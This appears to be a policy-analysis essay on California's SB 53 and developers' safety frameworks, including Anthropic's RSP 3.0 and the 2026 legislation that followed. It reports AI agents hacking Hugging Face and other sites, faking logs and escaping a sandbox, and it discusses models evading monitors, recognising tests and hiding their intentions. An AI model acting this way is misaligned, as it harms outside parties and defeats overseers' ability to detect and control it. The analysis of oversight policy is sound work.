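A disclosure law is a poor explanation for Anthropic's suspension of live internet access. A change caused by such a law would probably come around the time a duty began and address something the law covered. Anthropic suspended access nine months after SB 53 took effect, when it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. California's reporting rules apparently did not cover such incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, which no developer disclosure law covers, also stopped connecting models to the internet in hacking tests after one of them affected outsiders. An accident was evidently enough to cause the change without a legal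 requirement.

Publicity may still have helped, since other companies searched their own records only after OpenAI's incident became public. But OpenAI made that disclosure voluntarily.

### How the rules can reward the wrong response

SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their promises but does not require any particular promise, which gives them more reason to make smaller promises that are easier to keep. A pledge to delay any model that fails a certain test costs the developer nothing until a model fails. The developer must then choose between losing weeks of revenue and risking a lawsuit.

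The record doesn't yet show that the law had this effect. In Zhu's data, 78% of the material changes developers made to existing commitments before 2026 weakened, removed or relocated them, compared with 72% afterwards. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the two periods cover different companies. Developers had other reasons to weaken commitments. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI loosened 30 of the 32 existing commitments it materially changed. One of its new clauses let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, which suggests it was thinking about competition.

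A separate compliance document lets a company keep its ambitious promises while limiting which of them the state can enforce:

1. The company already has a voluntary framework.
2. A law requires it to publish a framework and penalises it for breaking what it publishes.
3. The company writes a second document and designates that one as its framework under the law.
4. The state can penalise a breach of the second document. For the voluntary one, it has to rely mainly on the ban on misleading statements.
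5. Readers may continue to judge the company by the voluntary document, which usually goes further.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have taken these steps. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published its separate document three and a half months later. Someone with a similar complaint today would first have to check that the new document includes the missing safeguard. The new document also covers only models that meet the legal definitions, while the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on a computing threshold. A capable model trained with less computing power may therefore be covered only by the voluntary promises.

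Companies can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. California and the EU define severe risks differently from the companies and from each other, and a single text that satisfied everyone would be hard to read. Keeping the documents separate may also preserve more ambitious statements, because a company that faced a penalty for every sentence would probably delete the boldest ones. OpenAI's legal document is not weaker in every respect. It has the lower threshold for severe harm, and it commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, but the commitment is now in the document that California can enforce.

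Reporting duties can also discourage developers from looking for risks. Suppose a risk assessment of an internal model would cost a developer $2 million, and the developer values what it would learn at $3 million. It runs the assessment. Now suppose it must report the result, and there is a 20% chance of a bad one, which would cost it $10 million in delays and scrutiny. The expected cost rises from $2 million to $4 million, so the developer does better by skipping the assessment. It could also save money by running a less thorough one that is less likely to find anything. Arnold and Llerena would remove this choice by setting minimum requirements for the assessment.

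In California, only Cal OES could see signs of this, because the summaries of internal risk are confidential. However, Anthropic's voluntary policy created a similar incentive. According to GovAI, crossing the higher capability thresholds in the old policy would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Companies don't always give in to such pressure. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on its stronger biological safeguards although it wasn't sure its model needed them.

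Compliance can also take time away from safety work. Zhu's collection includes eleven versions of four Anthropic documents dated between February 24 and July 29, 2026: five of the Responsible Scaling Policy, three of the compliance framework, two of a safety roadmap and one of an internal policy on reporting violations. The same specialists may have to write these documents and run the safety tests, but no developer seems to have published how many hours it spends on each. Much of this writing was voluntary, so the law isn't responsible for all the time it took. Writing such documents can also help safety work. Anthropic found that writing a report on its safeguards in 2025 improved its understanding of the risks.

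### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

The most debated revision of any safety framework came on February 24, 2026, when Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed a general commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the earlier policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model became too capable for the existing safeguards, Anthropic was supposed to pause until it had better ones.

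It also moved the most demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, from Anthropic's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic dropped its promise to make an "affirmative case", once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, that it had made the risks acceptable. It raised the threshold for automated research to a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Zhu counted 60 existing commitments that changed materially, of which 56 became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere.

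Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It added a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, against which it will publicly grade itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months that also covers some internal models. It promised to try to match a rival's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. It also kept a narrower commitment to pause. If Anthropic has a model that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

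#### The company's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. A company that paused on such evidence would struggle to persuade others to follow. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security as "currently not possible".

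These reasons rest on an argument about collective action that Anthropic makes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and those that stopped will lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is plausible, but it also permits what a company in a profitable race would want to do anyway. Anthropic concedes in the same passage that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

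#### The critics' reading

CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) presented the change as a retreat under competitive pressure. An Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Chris Painter, the director of METR, liked the new reports and roadmap but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which small rationalisations gradually lead a company to do things it would once have refused to do (Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*).

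Other critics felt that Anthropic had broken its word. The company disagreed, since the old policy let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. But this escape clause was in a footnote, and GovAI notes that Anthropic had let people believe the pause commitment was binding. GovAI's own researchers at first viewed the revision rather negatively, because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer it on balance, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They thought it better for the company to admit that it wouldn't pause than to retain a promise it wouldn't keep.

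They also feared that other developers would use the revision as an excuse. Six weeks later Meta stopped ruling out the release of models at its "high" risk level. Meta may have been copying, but its revision also contained 57 new commitments and had probably been under way well before February.

#### Did the law play any part?

If SB 53 had led Anthropic to promise less, one would expect the push for the change to start after the company knew the law was coming, and the loosened promises to be ones the law would have made enforceable. Neither seems to be true. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, began pushing for it in February 2025, five months before Senator Wiener added the transparency duties to SB 53. And in December, two months before the revision, Anthropic had already designated its compliance framework as the document for SB 53 and other legal requirements, leaving the Responsible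 Scaling Policy voluntary. It therefore had little need to weaken the policy to avoid a fine. (The EU's code was already in preparation in February 2025, so European law is harder to rule out.)

The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic that week is an even weaker explanation. The push for the change had started a year earlier, and the Pentagon's demand, which Anthropic refused, wasn't about the policy's rules on pausing development.

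The law did matter indirectly. Anthropic had a separate compliance document, which made it easier to revise its voluntary one without changing its legal commitments. It also modelled its non-binding public goals on the transparency approach it had recommended to legislators. Most directly, it cited slow government action as a reason for dropping promises that it believed made sense only if everyone had to keep them. On that account, the law required too little of Anthropic's competitors.

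So far, version 3.0 has mainly changed what Anthropic promises. It didn't switch off any existing safeguard, and nobody knows whether the company would have paused under the old policy. The difference will become visible only if Anthropic builds a model it considers unacceptably dangerous and has to decide what to do.

### Does the law stop a later retreat?

Supporters of SB 53 have a good argument that the law is useful even if it merely copies existing practice. Developers are most likely to drop voluntary commitments when these become burdensome, which is also when they matter most. Legislators can prevent this by writing the commitments into law while they are still easy to keep. Anthropic made this argument in December 2025, when it wrote that SB 53 ensured developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as competition intensified.

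This is right about publication. A large developer can no longer legally take down its framework or stop publishing transparency reports on its frontier models. Before 2026, no law written for frontier AI prohibited either.

The law does much less to stop developers from dropping particular commitments. Two months after Anthropic made the argument, it gave up its best-known promise. SB 53 didn't apply because the promise was in the company's voluntary policy. Even if the promise had been in the framework the law requires, Anthropic would only have had to publish the change with a justification.

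Anthropic's compliance framework has also changed. Six days after version 3.0 came out, the company revised the risk tiers in all four categories of its legal document. It revised the document again in June and July, partly to match later changes to the voluntary policy, which by then had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some of these revisions may have made the tiers stricter, though outsiders can't check without the withdrawn versions. But Anthropic is evidently changing the legal document to follow the voluntary policy, when the legal document should set a minimum that holds even if the voluntary policy changes.

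A legal minimum can become the norm, even for developers that had been doing more. In one small example, Microsoft switched from discussing its framework every six months to discussing it yearly, the minimum in California and the EU, and attributed the change to its regulatory obligations.

European rules set a firmer minimum. The Code of Practice bars signatories from proceeding with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable, so Anthropic is still committed to a version of the promise it dropped in February. In the United States, a better test of the argument would be a developer in financial trouble that wanted to remove a commitment like OpenAI's not to deploy a model above acceptable risk from its legally required framework. SB 53 would at least force it to do so publicly.

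### Why better practice may not mean lower risk

Even a real change in practice may prevent little harm. OpenAI's wider monitoring helps only if the monitors cover the dangerous runs, detect the dangerous behaviour and alert someone who can stop it in time. For example, if they cover 90% of dangerous runs, detect the behaviour in 80% of those, and half of the detections lead to a successful intervention, they prevent 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, of the harm. That figure will fall if newer models get better at evading the monitors, as OpenAI's tests suggest they might.

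A safeguard can also make test results less informative. Claude has no live internet access during Anthropic's internal evaluations, so it can't affect real websites. But the tests may look more artificial as a result, which makes it easier for a model to recognise them and behave differently. Separately, Anthropic reports that its biological safeguards block dangerous content better than before, but it can't say how much risk this removes because it still doesn't know how much its models would help an attacker.

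The danger may also come from developers the law doesn't cover. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, expects "persistent" attacks by AI systems and thinks the threat comes from open models, many of them Chinese, that are only months behind the best closed ones. Suppose companies under disclosure laws account for 60% of the total risk and everyone else for 40%. If the covered companies halve the risk they pose, the total falls by 30%. But if the risk from everyone else also doubles, the total ends up 10% higher than it started.

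Careful practice by some developers could increase the risk from others if it slows the careful ones enough for a less careful company to take the lead. Anthropic made this argument for dropping its pause commitment, and it is not the only one with this concern. A Google DeepMind employee who wanted the US government to help slow the race told Business Insider that only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" the employee asked, according to The Next Web.

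## Has disclosure led to stronger laws?

Even if disclosure doesn't change developers' behaviour, it could reduce risk later by showing lawmakers what a stronger law should contain. California had plenty of new evidence and several tougher proposals in 2026, but little of the publicly known evidence came through SB 53. By early December, the state had not yet set a safety standard that frontier developers must meet.

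SB 53's defenders expected more legislation to follow. Ziosi and colleagues, who want lawmakers to gather evidence first and regulate on it later, write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Their argument implies that lawmakers should have learned things from SB 53's disclosures that they would not otherwise have known, and then used them. An outsider can check whether this has happened.

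### Bills that came before the hack

Some of the stronger rules had been enacted or were advancing before the public knew of any rogue agents. Illinois enacted its audit requirement on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. California's Senate had already passed SB 813, a bill on independent checking of AI systems, by 31 votes to 7, according to *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 1 hearing.

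In the version the committee considered, a state commission would write two sets of standards for AI auditors. Auditors would use the minimum standard to check whether a system complied with state law, and the advanced standard to check whether it went well beyond that. Those with the expertise to assess systems against the advanced standard could become "independent verification organizations". A companion bill, AB 1405, created a state registry of AI auditors and rules on their independence.

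The committee argued that the lack of any audit requirement mattered more now that industry, federal policymakers and other states increasingly supported one. It quoted Anthropic, which in 2024 expected third-party testing to become compulsory eventually but thought the way to find the right standards was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". It also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in June 2026 that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI". Amodei wanted qualified outsiders to test the largest models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

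Anthropic had thus moved from gathering evidence to demanding rules, the same shift that defenders of SB 53 hoped lawmakers would make. But Anthropic builds and tests such models itself, so it could learn that they were becoming dangerous without a state filing.

### From the hack to the December bills

Efforts to strengthen the laws sped up after OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. At an Assembly hearing a week later, a Cal OES official said the attack had fallen below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law on August 21, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in early September.

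Then, on September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further changes. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives as its grounds "revelations" about apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products and about agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It put four ideas to the agencies:

- independent verifiers working inside the largest developers' offices;
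- outside verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, which verifiers would test regularly;
- a wider definition of critical safety incident that would cover the recent losses of control.

Newsom had vetoed a bill containing a shutdown requirement two years earlier. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes the change to growing public alarm. Besides the hacks, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and Amodei had called for a slowdown in development. Kuang also describes Newsom as a likely presidential contender in 2028, and he used the order to attack President Trump's inaction. Political ambition and public alarm would both have pushed Newsom toward the order, so its timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

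The legislature held another hearing on October 27, this time on the outcomes of SB 53. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that members questioned experts and company executives about cases in which developers had lost control of agents. The privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promised a package of bills as soon as the legislature returned. Earlier that month, Anthropic had written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

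The agencies' report came out on November 18, written with four outside experts. Its central proposal is that the state, rather than each company, should set baseline safety standards, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists other recommendations:

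- developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days;
- whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees;
- the state would license auditors, and would consider assigning them to developers itself;
- developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the government could limit that use.

The last proposal, which concerns recursive self-improvement (an AI model designing its own successor without human input), became the subject of the first bills. Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act when the new session opened on December 7. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the act would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers can devote to self-improvement.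 Cal OES would adjust the caps every quarter, and outsiders would verify the companies' monthly safety reports. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package lawmakers presented that day also included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans.

### Where the information came from

Lawmakers had a great deal of information to act on by December. The table traces the main items to whoever made them public.

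| What became known | When | Who made it known | Did SB 53 require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous agent had attacked Hugging Face | July 16 | The victim | No |
| The agents were OpenAI's | July 21 | OpenAI, voluntarily | No, according to Cal OES |
| Anthropic's and Meta's systems had also entered outside systems | From late July | The companies, voluntarily | Apparently not |
| Hundreds of agents had joined the attack, and some had faked logs | Late August | METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI's invitation | No |
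| OpenAI was linked to the hijacking of a German website in May | Early September | Reuters | Apparently not |
| Claude had taken unintended actions on government websites | October 9 | Anthropic, voluntarily | Apparently not |
| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | November 16 | The Attorney General, from OpenAI's answers to an investigation | No |

Only the last item came from legal pressure, and that pressure came from an investigation rather than a reporting rule. Cal OES may hold confidential reports unknown outside the state government. But Newsom's order relies on "revelations", and the incidents it asks agencies to add to the definition were already public. On the available record, SB 53's reporting channel did not supply the facts that led California to act.

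SB 53 may still have made the response easier, partly because it failed in public. Because the law had a reporting threshold, an official had to tell a legislative hearing that one of the most alarming AI incidents so far didn't meet it. The law also gave Newsom a definition that he could order agencies to widen. Two of the order's four ideas, the wider definition and the verification of developers' documents, build directly on SB 53. The other two, outside auditors and a shutdown capability, were in the vetoed SB 1047.

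SB 53 also made a state office, Cal OES, responsible for receiving information about frontier AI, and the office has since gained staff and influence. The Government Operations Agency consulted it on the November report, a member of *Trust but Verify*'s writing group now works there, and the Becker bill would let it adjust the caps. Creating a new office during a scare would probably have taken longer than using an existing one.

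The comparison with Washington seems to support this view, since Congress had the same news without a transparency law, and it did less. But Washington also had a president who opposed regulation and called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", which is enough to explain the difference. The more cautious conclusion is that SB 53 affected the form and perhaps the speed of California's response, while victims, journalists and the companies' own announcements gave the state its reason to act.

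### What Cal OES receives in confidence

The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use ought to be the best evidence that SB 53 produces, because they cover models the public can't see. They are also the hardest to turn into policy. SB 53 requires Cal OES to let only staff with a specific need to know read them, and the clause that lets the office share incident reports with other officials does not mention the summaries. An official who read something worrying in a summary could presumably raise the general problem with colleagues, but a legislator drafting a bill has no right to read the summary itself.

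Starting in 2027, the annual report will give an anonymised account of critical safety incidents, but it won't fill the gap because it doesn't have to include anything about the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must also leave out information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

The industry is so small that it is hard to keep the report both anonymous and informative. Readers would know whose agents were involved if it described an attack by hundreds of coordinated agents, but they would learn little if it said only that Cal OES had reviewed "one loss-of-control incident". The first edition may contain very little anyway, since the best-known incidents of 2026 apparently didn't qualify.

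The report can't have influenced the 2026 proposals because it wasn't yet due. The summaries could have influenced them through the Cal OES staff whom the Government Operations Agency consulted, but no public document shows that they did. The November recommendations weakly suggest that the summaries are not enough. If the summaries reliably showed how much computing power developers devote to automating AI research, the state would have less need to propose a separate duty to disclose it.

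Lawmakers could make the summaries more useful without publishing them. A few legislators and their technical staff could read them under a duty of secrecy, as members of congressional intelligence committees read classified material. Cal OES could also publish aggregate figures, such as how many developers assessed internal models for loss of control and how many had an outsider check the result.

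### What if the first serious incident is irreversible?

Improving laws in response to incidents works only if society can still respond after the early ones. This is usually true of aircraft crashes. Investigators study a crash, regulators change a rule, and the next aircraft is safer. It might not be true of an engineered pandemic, or of a model that escapes and copies itself beyond anyone's control, because the clear evidence for a stronger law could come too late for the law to help.

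The sooner lawmakers respond to serious incidents, the less likely it is that an irreversible one happens before they act. Suppose each serious incident has an independent 5% chance of being irreversible, and lawmakers act only after three. The chance that none of the three is irreversible is 0.95³, or about 86%. If the risk per incident is 20%, that chance falls to 0.8³, or about 51%. If lawmakers acted after a single incident, the figures would be 95% and 80%.

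The usual reply is that every event that kills thousands may be preceded by many smaller failures with the same causes, and that a government can learn from those. For example, the Hugging Face attack injured nobody, yet Newsom issued the order 59 days after OpenAI's admission. The recommendations followed within four months and the first bills within five.

That reply is a strong argument for learning from near misses, but a weaker one for SB 53, because the law's definition of an incident excludes most near misses. Some dangers may also give no useful warning. A model that hides its intentions until it can act on them would look safe until then, and someone trying to build a weapon with a downloaded model may fail several times without any developer seeing the attempts.

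People can also learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's rubber seals because earlier flights with damaged seals had returned safely. In 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. After dozens of sandbox escapes that did little harm, a developer or regulator could likewise start to treat escapes as normal.

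Even a prompt political response takes time to become law. A California bill enacted in the 2027 regular session would normally take effect on January 1, 2028, more than 17 months after the attack, unless lawmakers passed it as an urgent measure, which takes a two-thirds vote. If Epoch AI is right that the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the amount needed would drop by over 90% in that time. The laws Newsom signed in September are also slow to start. Under the order, the state has until May 1, 2027 to publish criteria for verification organisations, and the deadline for the auditor law is December 1, 2027.

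The case for gathering evidence before legislating is stronger for detailed testing standards than for emergency shutdown powers. A testing standard costs developers money every day and may test for the wrong thing, so it makes sense to learn more before writing one. A power to order a shutdown costs much less until someone uses it, and it can't help in an emergency if lawmakers pass it afterward. Lawmakers who are unsure about standards could therefore pass the emergency power first, provided that a court can review orders quickly and officials have enough information to know when to issue them.

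### Why companies began to ask for regulation

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53, which it backed only after Newsom had signed it. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, it argued that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. A year later, it became the first major developer to ask for changes to strengthen SB 53. Its position seems to have been shifting before the hack, because it had also backed the New York and Illinois laws. But its request to regulate models during training came a month after its own models had escaped from a test.

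OpenAI's request was narrower than it sounded. The Next Web quotes OpenAI as saying that developers should monitor for conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That covers the Hugging Face attack, but probably not agents that fake their logs inside OpenAI or the model that left its sandbox to post on GitHub. OpenAI also made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little chance of it becoming law.

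Critics had less flattering explanations for the change. Business Insider's Pranav Dixit pointed out that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. It had also already paid for new safeguards, so it would lose little from a rule that made rivals buy them. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that some companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

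Anthropic's proposals met the same suspicion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading developers. The legislation would also let the government block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei did not support a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

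Regulatory capture means an industry shapes rules to serve itself, often by making it harder for newcomers to compete. The danger Sacks describes is real, because the companies that understand frontier models best will have a lot of influence over any technical standard, and a compulsory wait could protect the leading companies from each other.

But self-interest doesn't explain every part of the plan. Amodei's plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, and a leading company loses the most by waiting because its rivals can use the time to catch up. California's proposals go further than either company's in some respects. The Becker bill targets the five fastest-moving developers, not their smaller competitors. How Anthropic and OpenAI lobby on that bill will reveal more about their motives than their essays do. A self-interested proposal may still be a good one, so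 lawmakers also have to ask how each rule would affect risk.

### Do transparency laws displace stronger ones?

New York offers the best evidence that disclosure laws can hold back stronger ones. Its act lost its ban on unreasonably risky models when Governor Kathy Hochul brought the text close to California's SB 53. Because California already had a weaker law, companies could ask for consistency between states instead of having to argue against safety standards. OpenAI calls its version of this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that then become the national standard. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, SB 53's requirements would become the most that any state could impose.

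California's history is less clear. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senator Scott Wiener thinks it was a mistake to settle for SB 53, which is narrower than SB 1047, his earlier bill. SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability from 2025, about three years before a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect. But Newsom caused that delay by vetoing SB 1047 before SB 53 existed, and the realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably no law.

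Demand for regulation continued after SB 53. Within 15 months of its signing, Illinois had added audits to a similar law, California had created a system for certifying verifiers, and California's governor had proposed binding standards. OpenAI's Chris Lehane now wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development. These developments are hard to reconcile with the claim that transparency laws make stronger ones politically impossible, though a dramatic hack may have overcome resistance that would otherwise have lasted.

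Since SB 53, California has mostly passed preparatory laws. SB 813 and AB 1405 set up verifiers and regulate auditors, but requiring frontier developers to admit them is still only a proposal. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI among its favourable reactions. Bullock praised the November report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra says that trust in AI must come from "verification, not pinky promises". He takes office in January and has pledged to move quickly on standards, verification and shutdown powers.
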